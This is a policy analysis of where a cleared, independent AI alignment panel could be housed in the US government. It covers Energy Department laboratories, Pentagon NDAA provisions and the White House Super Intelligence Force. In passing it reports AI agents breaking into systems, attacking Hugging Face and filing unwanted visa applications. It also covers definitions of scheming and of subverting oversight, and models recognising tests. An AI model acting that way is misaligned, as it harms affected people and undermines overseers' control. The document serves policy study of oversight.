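The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992. The laboratories use simulations, smaller experiments and inspections of stockpiled warheads to judge whether aging warheads would still work. Los Alamos and Livermore, which have competed to design weapons since the 1950s, review each other's conclusions. Each year the directors of all three laboratories must give the secretaries of energy and defense their own assessments of the weapons, and each director must use a "red team" of experts to challenge the findings. The secretaries must send the directors' reports to the President unchanged, and the President forwards them to Congress.

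Alignment experts face a difficulty similar to the laboratories', because nobody can safely test whether a highly capable model would escape if it had the chance. But the laboratories have data from more than 1,000 test explosions, and a warhead, unlike a model, cannot behave differently because someone is inspecting it. A rule against changing reports would help ease the fear that officials will tone down CAISI's findings.

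NNSA has also let outsiders check the laboratories' work. In 2006 JASON reviewed the laboratories' estimates of how long the plutonium cores of warheads last and found that most types should last at least a century. NNSA released a short unclassified summary. The study is a close precedent for a cleared alignment panel, although JASON did not choose the question.

### Testing Claude for nuclear risk

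In April 2024, NNSA and the AI company Anthropic agreed to test whether the company's Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) revealed the tests that November, a month after President Biden called for classified testing in a national security memorandum.

By Anthropic's account, NNSA staff spent a year in a secure environment trying to get dangerous answers from Claude. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it, and the company used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

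NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could share everything with the other. Anthropic therefore wrote hundreds of artificial prompts based on examples from the agency, and NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. Such prompts are rare in real use, so even a false alarm rate too low to show up in this test could produce many mistaken flags. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, it flagged some harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. It also caught the company's own testers, who did not know it was running.

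Anthropic published the safeguard's method and accuracy figures and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Firstpost had reported during the pilot that Anthropic was disclosing no findings, and Anthropic's later account still did not say what NNSA's staff had managed to get out of Claude. The secrecy is understandable, but outsiders cannot judge how serious a danger prompted the safeguard.

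The program shows that a weapons agency and a developer can work together without giving up their secrets. It is weaker evidence about alignment, because NNSA was looking for misuse by people, and a model that refuses every question about bombs could still pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

Livermore has since helped build a broader platform, the Mjölnir AI Testbed, where power companies and others in the energy sector can upload models and attack them. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* explains that the platform measures how easily an attacker can manipulate a model or make it leak information. This testing is closer to alignment than nuclear screening is, but it mainly measures a model's resistance to outsiders.

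### Contractors and their staff

The government owns nearly all the laboratories but pays an outside organization to run each one. Triad National Security, a partnership of two university systems and the research nonprofit Battelle, runs Los Alamos, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia. Their scientists work for the contractor and are not federal employees. (The National Energy Technology Laboratory, which has federal staff, is the exception.)

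The contractors that run the laboratories can hire more easily than federal agencies can. They do not have to follow the civil service pay scale, so they can avoid some of the limits that the America First Policy Institute blamed for the government's shortage of AI talent. They can also hire foreign researchers for unclassified work. However, they cannot match the pay at leading AI companies, and a new recruit may wait months for a clearance.

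The contractor also gives scientists some protection from politicians, because an energy secretary could not dismiss a group of them as directly as Hegseth removed the Pentagon's advisers. But the department approves each laboratory's director, grades the contractor's performance and can give the contract to someone else. The University of California had run Los Alamos alone since 1943. After a series of security and management failures, the department opened the contract to competition, and a consortium took over in 2006. A contractor therefore has reason to avoid upsetting the department, even if its scientists have secure jobs.

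The department also controls clearances, so a fixed term would give a member of an alignment panel little protection. The member could still lose access to the evidence if the department revoked their clearance. In 1954 its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war and later, as a government adviser, opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The energy secretary voided that decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

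Laboratory scientists work for contractors, not the federal government, so FACA would normally cover a panel of them that the department set up for advice, but it might not cover one that a contractor created and ran by itself.

### Energy clearances and Restricted Data

Congress created a category of secrets called Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and revised it in 1954. Restricted Data covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of these materials to produce energy, except for information that the government has declassified or removed from the category. Restricted Data is classified by law from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works outside government and has never seen a secret file, whereas an ordinary government document is classified only if an official decides it should be.

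The government relied on this rule in 1979, when it persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, so higher courts never settled how broadly the rule applies.

If an AI model worked out an undisclosed detail of a weapon's design, its answer might be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on a company's server. A developer that tested for this without government involvement could create secrets its staff were not cleared to read. This is a strong reason to do the nuclear part of any testing with the Energy Department, whoever does the rest.

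The department issues its own Q and L clearances, which correspond roughly to Top Secret and Secret. Some weapons data has further access controls. A Top Secret clearance from another agency does not automatically give access to Restricted Data. An alignment panel would probably need access to intelligence compartments more often than to bomb designs, and a Q clearance does not cover those compartments.

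### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much larger role for the department in September 2025. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would cover systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

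The program would offer classified tests of how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", including a loss-of-control scenario. The bill recognizes such a scenario if a system does any of the following:

- acts against its instructions or programming
- breaks rules set by its designers or operators
- changes its rules or safety constraints without authorization
- operates beyond its intended scope
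- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity.

This definition covers much more than systems that people cannot readily correct or stop. A coding assistant that edits a file it was told to leave alone would count, even if the user reversed the change a minute later. The breadth is useful for research because small failures may be early signs of larger ones, but a count of such incidents would be of little use without a measure of their severity. The bill treats "scheming", in which a system deceives its operators about its abilities or aims, as a separate type of incident.

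Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the system. The list is not exhaustive, so the secretary could probably also ask for the internal logs that matter after a break-in. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The duty to cooperate would begin when a company took steps to start a training run, so it would cover models still in internal testing, as the models that attacked Hugging Face were.

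A developer that cooperated fully could still release a model that had performed badly in the tests. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, notes that the bill gives the department no direct regulatory power but argues that the compulsory disclosure and fines amount to regulation in practice. It also notes that the bill provides no new funding, a serious gap for a program that would test the largest models.

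Congress would receive a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days, with an analysis of the test results and an assessment of whether the systems could escape human control. The secretary would update the plan at least once a year until the program expired after seven years. Staff would also develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization. Each developer would get a report on its own system, but the bill does not require a public version. The bill also does not create an advisory panel, though outside experts could take part through classified third-party assessments, which the department would arrange "to the extent feasible".

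The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. In September 2026 the two senators asked congressional leaders for a vote in a letter that cited the summer's rogue-agent incidents, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax.

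Other lawmakers have mostly looked outside the Energy Department for a tester. Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that those talks had stalled by the end of September. Among the main proposals surveyed in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers over dangerous models to the commerce secretary, and the AI Kill Switch Act would give them to the secretary of homeland security.

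The Hawley and Blumenthal bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That may help AI legislation in general, but Trump will still have his veto, and it is still unsettled which department would get the work.

A narrower House bill fits better with what the laboratories already do. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would create a nuclear evaluation program at NNSA. *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, from the Utah radio station KDXU, reports that the bill would apply to companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years. The tests would also look for deceptive behavior and unpredictable actions in high-stakes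 settings, which would bring some alignment work into a nuclear program. The bill's sponsors, Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs, joined Representative Don Beyer in November to outline a wider safety bill. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes compulsory incident reports and emergency authority to stop dangerous models.

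### An alignment panel at a laboratory

The best argument for housing the panel at the laboratories is that it could run experiments on secret material instead of only reading about them. Members could ask laboratory staff to put a model on a classified computer, give it a realistic weapons or intelligence task and see whether it followed instructions. Few other places in government have the computers, guards and scientists on one site. The laboratories have also outlasted many changes of administration, whereas CAISI lost two directors within months.

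Access to companies is less certain. Anthropic cooperated with NNSA by choice, and another developer could decline. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require developers to cooperate, but an advisory panel would still need a clause giving its members the right to see what the department collected.

The panel's freedom to choose its questions would depend on who created it. If it were a departmental committee under FACA, a federal officer would approve its agenda. A group inside a laboratory would have a little more freedom, because Congress lets the laboratories spend a small share of their budgets on research they propose. The department oversees this spending, but the group could use the money for an early study of hidden goals in AI systems without a request from any agency.

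The biggest drawback of housing the panel at an Energy Department laboratory is the difficulty of publishing its work. Many government records are automatically declassified after 25 years, but nuclear information classified as Restricted Data is exempt, and weapons agencies are used to releasing little. Most alignment findings would contain no nuclear information, so the panel could keep them apart from Restricted Data from the start. If members tested a model on weapons tasks, though, department reviewers would have to clear any public account of the results.

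### Promotion, money and expertise

The department would also be judging a technology it promotes. It leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to connect supercomputers, AI systems and scientific data. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years (Edwards, 2026, *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*). The department has signed agreements with 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft, to advance the mission. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told lawmakers in April 2026 that the country was turning against AI and warned of the risk "if we don't market it better", according to FedScoop's *Energy secretary sees ‘growing’ opposition to AI as ‘very real’ risk*. A secretary with that view might not welcome a panel's warning that AI systems were hard to control.

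Congress dealt with a similar conflict in 1974, when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate agency. The weapons and research work eventually went to the Energy Department. Congress later gave safety oversight of the weapons sites to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which is outside the department. Lawmakers have still considered combining the two jobs for AI. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes a failed 2024 bill that would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for a department program to develop AI and evaluate its risks.

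The laboratories have their own financial interest. Exchange Monitor, a nuclear trade publication, reported in its *Morning Briefing* (2026) that in July 2026 the White House planned to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission and the department selected 278 projects at 342 institutions. HiddenLayer (2026), a security company in the Prometheus project, announced that Idaho National Laboratory leads the $60 million effort to use AI in nuclear energy, and that its partners include Sandia and two other laboratories. Scientists who hope to win the next award may hesitate to criticize the program that pays for it.

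The laboratories also rely on the companies whose models they might judge. In early 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that OpenAI employees with clearances would advise on AI safety there. The arrangement gives laboratory staff valuable experience with the models but makes them depend on the supplier for safety advice about its own product. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, adds that closer ties can strengthen defense research but also make the theft of intellectual property more damaging. A laboratory that held several companies' model weights would be an especially attractive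 target.

Supporters can reply that the laboratories already judge weapons they designed, and that rival laboratories and red teams help check those judgments. An institution that plans to use AI in weapons research also has a strong interest in knowing when the AI fails. These are good arguments for trusting laboratory scientists to report a technical fault, but they are less convincing if the right advice is to delay a program the secretary has promised to expand. Outside members, a separate budget and a duty to report directly to Congress would reduce the conflict of interest, but each would also weaken the department's control over the panel.

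The lack of alignment expertise may be easier to fix. Expertise in nuclear weapons does not help a physicist discover what goal a model has learned, and many of the people who study that question work at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. But the laboratories employ many computer scientists and could bring in alignment researchers as contractor staff or visiting experts. The panel could also sit elsewhere and use the laboratories only for classified experiments. A Senate bill to write CAISI into law would support this kind of cooperation by having NIST, the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation coordinate AI testbeds that draw on the national laboratories, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill to establish AI standards, testbeds gets renewed*. Such an arrangement would give alignment experts access to the secure computers without making them answer to the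 Genesis Mission's leaders, if the Energy Department agreed to let them in.

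## Defense Department options

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The act requires a steering committee on advanced AI and a team to assess the department's models, but it staffs both mainly with the department's own officials. Outside advice on alignment would have to come from a separate panel, which could sit in at least three places in or near the department.

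### The AI Futures Steering Committee

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the defense secretary until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the chief digital and AI officer.

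Their main duty is to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including AGI. They must also forecast how the technology will develop, assess what adversaries are doing with it, and study how it would affect military operations. Their strategy for adopting advanced AI must include ways to keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical", and ways to assess whether people could override a system. These requirements address something close to loss of control, although Congress used neither that term nor "alignment".

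The committee must meet at least once every three months. By January 31, 2027, the deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to the congressional defense committees. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. Neither Commerce plan has as firm a publication rule. The committee expires on December 31, 2027.

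The committee grew out of *S. 2604*, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. Rounds proposed the same leaders, nearly the same members, and the same dates for the report and the committee's end. His bill covered only AGI, which it defined as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. Congress dropped the definition and extended the work to other advanced AI. It also added the quarterly meetings, the policy on evaluation and risk, and the study of human override. It removed a request to consider paying for AGI through loans and purchase commitments.

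These changes brought the committee's work closer to AI alignment. Officials cannot put off the work by arguing that no system yet counts as AGI. But the duty to write a policy applies to systems more advanced than today's, so a failure in a model already in use fits better under the adoption strategy, which covers any "advanced or general purpose" AI.

In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public material by June 30, 2026 showing that the department had set up the committee or that it had met. The department doesn't have to announce either event, so the lack of material is weak evidence of a missed deadline. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Basumallik and colleagues warn that its busy members may pass the work to subordinates, who would satisfy Congress's requirements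 and leave the hard disagreements for later.

In March 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, pressed Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), published by Banks's office, reproduces the letter, in which he suggests six areas of study, nearly all about China. He asked whether AI could rapidly improve itself and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data center, but not how the department would notice that one of its own systems was pursuing the wrong goal.

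### Why officials cannot supply independent advice

Unlike a panel of advisers, a committee of this rank can carry out its own decisions, but that authority also makes its members poor judges of the results. The armed services use the AI systems, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the office that promotes those systems, and the deputy secretary signs the report to Congress. An officer who thought a system was unsafe would have to tell the people who had chosen it, some of whom could affect the officer's next post.

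Section 1535 leaves a small opening for outsiders. The secretary may appoint representatives of "innovation centers within the defense innovation ecosystem", and Congress defined that ecosystem as a regional network of private, academic and government institutions. A university researcher could therefore qualify for a seat. But a member from outside the federal government would normally bring the committee under FACA, because section 1535 contains no exemption. A secretary who wanted to avoid FACA's requirements would have a reason to appoint only federal officials.

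The committee can also listen to outside experts without making them members. Section 1535 neither forbids nor requires it to hear witnesses or ask for a study.

### The model-assessment team

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) sets out the department's more practical work on testing. It gave the secretary until June 1, 2026 to form a team under the chief digital and AI officer, with members from the services, the combatant commands and the offices that buy technology. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses, and guidelines for those it may buy. The framework must cover performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles.

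The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the department must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. It must brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone. The team ends in 2030. Basumallik and colleagues note that this timetable is slow for a field where companies release new models many times a year.

A bigger problem for alignment is the definition of a "major" system. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, and systems used only for research or testing are excluded. An experimental agent with 20 users and access to a sensitive network could be exempt from the compulsory assessment. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the excluded systems may be the department's most advanced and the hardest to monitor.

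The framework must also let the department rely on other agencies' assessments, which could include CAISI's tests. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) recommends adding more specific tests, for scheming and control, to the department's existing stages of testing and comparing the results with acceptable failure rates set in advance. This would give officials a clear basis for rejecting a model, provided that the model did not recognize the tests. Apollo evaluates models for misaligned behavior, so it would benefit from more demand for such tests.

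The team's leader, the chief digital and AI officer, has lost some standing in the department. The officer used to report to the deputy secretary, but in 2025 the department moved the office under research and engineering, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Some analysts feared that the move would sideline the office, while its acting second-in-command said the change had helped the staff work faster. Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the Pentagon renamed the office in November 2026 and said its mission was unchanged.

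Staffing suggests that the Pentagon has given AI oversight a lower priority than AI adoption. The office it chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy under Hegseth's name. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) quotes the strategy's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" to deal with anything that slows AI adoption. Kraus concludes that the department may apply the assessment framework with less attention to safety than Congress's wording suggests.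 This seems likely while the strategy remains in force.

### The fiscal 2027 act

Huber (2026) reported in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who’s Checking the Strategy?* that Congress was still negotiating the next authorization act at the end of November 2026. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain, with the parties far apart on defense spending.

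The drafts address human control mainly in the context of autonomous weapons. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House version would give the department a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify the commanders who authorize, supervise and stop the use of force. The Senate version has more detailed rules. Both drafts also cover reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the department. Those reports would be valuable to an alignment panel, which might otherwise never learn that a military system had ignored its instructions.

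Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed going further. His draft *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. Its staff would review AI companies' safety frameworks and classified material, run war games on AGI, and plan the government's response to a crisis. Hiring standards would include expertise in AI safety and alignment research. Staff could spend at least 90 days at a leading AI laboratory or company to keep their skills current.

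Harrigan offered the amendment in June, but the House may not have adopted it. Its attention to expertise is welcome, since neither section 1533 nor section 1535 requires including anyone who has worked on alignment. But the initiative would be another internal office. It would also have to consider whether the department should build AGI itself, and staff who recommended doing so might later find it hard to judge the project's safety impartially.

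S. 4656, a separate bill in the U.S. Congress, would require companies to notify the department of newly discovered model behavior that threatens national security, including "unauthorized autonomous action". None of these measures would create a panel of independent experts.

### Three places for an outside panel

The Defense Science Board is the department's traditional source of outside technical advice. It dates from 1956 and draws its members from universities, industry and retired officials. A federally funded research center, like those the RAND Corporation and the Institute for Defense Analyses run for the department, would give a panel a permanent research staff. Congress could also attach a panel to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions.

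| Seat | What members could see | Who writes the terms of reference | Who receives the report | Main threat to the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Science Board | Classified briefings and documents, if their owners agree | The secretary or an under secretary; Congress can also order a study | The official who asked for it, through the board's chair | The secretary can dismiss members he appoints |
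| Federally funded research center | Sensitive government and company data needed for each task | The sponsoring office, in agreement with the center | The sponsoring office, which usually controls release | The sponsor can stop ordering work |
| Testing office | Test records and data from across the department | The director, unless Congress writes them | The director, who reports to the secretary and Congress | The secretary can cut the office's staff |

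The Defense Science Board would be the quickest option, because an under secretary could create a task force on alignment by signing a page or two of instructions. The board has studied related subjects before, including autonomy in 2016. But the under secretary for research and engineering, who usually deals with the board, now also oversees the chief AI office. That under secretary could decline to ask the board about a system the office had promoted, or ask only how to deploy it faster.

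If an official is reluctant to request a study, Congress can order one itself. Kraus notes that Congress used section 907 of the 2026 act to ask the board how the department might reorganize its software work. A similar clause could order a study of hidden goals in military AI systems, but lawmakers would need to know enough about the issue to request it.

The board's members have little job security. Lloyd Austin, a Democratic appointee, removed most members of the department's advisory boards after he became secretary in 2021, and he suspended many boards' work while he reviewed them. Hegseth purged the boards again in April 2025. Secretaries from both parties have now removed board members, so a change of administration puts at risk any panel whose members the secretary appoints.

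The boards are more durable than their membership. Congress assigned the Defense Science Board its software study eight months after Hegseth's order, so lawmakers still expected it to function. A general science board can recover from a purge by recruiting from a large pool of engineers and former officials. Recruiting for an alignment panel would be harder because few people have both the expertise and a clearance, and some of them might refuse to serve after seeing their predecessors dismissed. If no statute protects a board, a secretary can also merge it with another or let its charter lapse.

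The secretary would not appoint a research center's experts and so could not dismiss them in the same way. Federal rules give these centers more access to sensitive government and company data than ordinary contractors get, and in return require them to be objective and free of conflicts of interest. The centers can keep a team on the same problem for years, which would suit alignment work better than occasional meetings. Some also have a little money for research they choose themselves, as the Energy Department's laboratories do.

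The sponsor still pays for nearly everything else. It reviews its agreement with the center at least every five years and can send the next task elsewhere, much as the Pentagon ended JASON's long-term contract in 2019. Congress may find this pressure harder to notice than a mass dismissal.

The 2026 act also allows the secretary to set up National Security and Defense AI Institutes at host institutions outside the department to study the science of military AI and build test beds. Apollo suggests the institutes could examine threats from misaligned behavior and set realistic traps to see whether a model misbehaves. An institute could run experiments for a panel based elsewhere.

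The testing office has the strongest formal position. Congress created it in 1983 so that the officials who develop and buy weapons would not have the final say on whether those weapons work. The President appoints its director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for removing the director. The director can communicate directly with the secretary and sends Congress an annual report, with an unclassified version if the report is classified. An alignment panel could use the same route if Congress required that report to include the panel's findings.

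But recent cuts show that a legal mandate can do little to protect an office's capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. He projected that this would save $300 million a year. The office sent six rounds of layoff notices before a government-wide pause in November, and its staffing has since partly recovered. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the cuts included staff who assessed individual weapon programs, and warned that continued shortages would make effective oversight difficult.

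Congress responded in a limited way. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) explains that section 1507 of the act bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational testing unless he first gives Congress a specified certification. Lawmakers could protect an alignment panel's staff in the same way. But they have also created a faster testing route for new software programs, which could leave the office less time to examine the AI systems that most need it.

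### Close to the decision, and to the user

The best reason to put the panel at the Defense Department is that the panel's advice would matter most there. The department decides whether to connect a model to a weapon, an intelligence feed or a planning system, and a panel at Commerce or Energy might not hear of the decision until months later. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* quotes Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, as saying that up to 2 million people a week now use GenAI.mil, the department's platform for commercial AI models, compared with about 80,000 users of AI across the department before it opened. Even if he exaggerates a little, the department has more experience of how soldiers and civilian staff use these systems than an outside laboratory could reproduce.

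Being a customer also gives the department leverage. CAISI has to ask developers for access, whereas the Pentagon can require logs, test results and cooperation after an incident in its contracts. A panel could recommend such terms and use the resulting information. However, a developer can refuse the contract. The department's dispute with Anthropic over terms in February 2026 showed that negotiations can break down even with an established supplier.

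Officials inside the department may also be more interested in the subject than Hegseth's strategy suggests. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported on a survey in which dozens of current and former officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half the respondents had served in the Defense Department. The survey cannot show what officials in general believe, but it suggests that some people in the department would be willing to talk to a panel.

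The main objection is that the user of the systems would choose the panel's questions. In September, Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach." He may be right about competition with China, but an official with that view has far more reason to ask a panel how to make a model more useful than whether to withdraw it. The panel could then produce accurate studies for years without examining the system that worried its members most.

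Supporters can point out that the department has faced this conflict in testing weapons, and its solution, a testing director who reports directly to Congress, has lasted four decades. That is a good precedent for an alignment panel with its own statute, members the secretary does not appoint and a duty to report to the armed services committees. It is a poor argument for an ordinary advisory board, because the secretary would control its membership and an under secretary would choose the questions it studies.

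## Intelligence community options and the Super Intelligence Force

President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026. The director coordinates 18 intelligence agencies and offices that mostly watch foreign governments and groups, so American AI companies were not an obvious part of his job. His new role makes the intelligence community a more plausible home for an alignment panel, but the task force consists mainly of officials who already work for the President.

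### A task force of officials

Clayton has three vice chairs: Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, lists Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the other members. It also names two outside participants: David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar and now co-chairs the President's science council, and Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state under George W. Bush.

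The task force reports to the President and his chief of staff. Susie Wiles was chief of staff when Trump announced the task force, but Stephen Miller replaced her on November 9 (Whisnant, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*, 2026). A chief of staff has a large say in which papers and people reach the President, so the task force had to win over Miller about five weeks after it started.

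*White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members adopted a charter at their first official meeting on October 15. They have 120 days, until around February 12, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and how the government should respond. They must also review how companies tell the government about hacks and breaches, and recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing legal authority. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks* adds that they will consider possible steps by Congress. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main manager of risk. The charter allows the work to be extended beyond 120 days or transferred to an agency. Either change would be a natural time to attach an expert panel.

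Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the companies' safety promises, and Michael is building a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). The Justice Department has created its own task force, which is the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

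The group's first case was a control failure. During tests between May and August, Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said officials immediately told the company to help those affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. Outside advisers could not have given such an order, but they could have helped the officials judge whether the company's explanation made technical sense.

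That technical judgment would also need some independence from the officials who use AI. The task force's leaders run agencies that buy, use or police the technology, and they report to the President who appointed them. Michael decides how developers will report their failures, and he also oversees the Pentagon's chief AI office, which promotes military AI. An independent panel would not report to him, so it could more easily tell him that the reporting system was missing something important.

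The presence of Sacks and Rice does not necessarily bring the task force under FACA. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders bring a presidential committee of officials under the act only if they can vote on or veto its decisions. The two could therefore speak at meetings closed to the public. The task force held its November 12 meeting behind closed doors, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

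### The White House accord and its deadlines

Much of the task force's work concerns the White House accord, formally a joint commitment on frontier responsibilities, which slightly predates the task force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that focuses on internal controls and independent audits and keeps the industry under self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

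The companies' commitments do cover alignment. They agreed to work with auditors who would assess whether AI systems do what their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also said they would work to keep their tools from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done that summer.

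On December 3, members of the task force met six companies to set dates for some of these promises. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, attended with the other five. CNA (2026) reported the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for controls that "monitor the alignment of models around critical areas".
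- By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board review compliance with the accord.

Both dates fall before the task force's deadline, so its members can check whether the companies did what they promised before advising the President. But meeting the dates is a poor test of the models themselves, because a company could do so by hiring an auditor, writing some standards and holding a board meeting, even if nobody had looked for a hidden goal.

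The companies will also hire their own auditors, who may be reluctant to risk losing a client. Kupor has suggested that auditors report to company boards and that officials still be able to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Those officials would need people who could tell a thorough alignment audit from a superficial one. A cleared panel could do this well, particularly when an audit covered a model in military or intelligence use, but the December milestones don't provide for such a reviewer.

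### The science council's study

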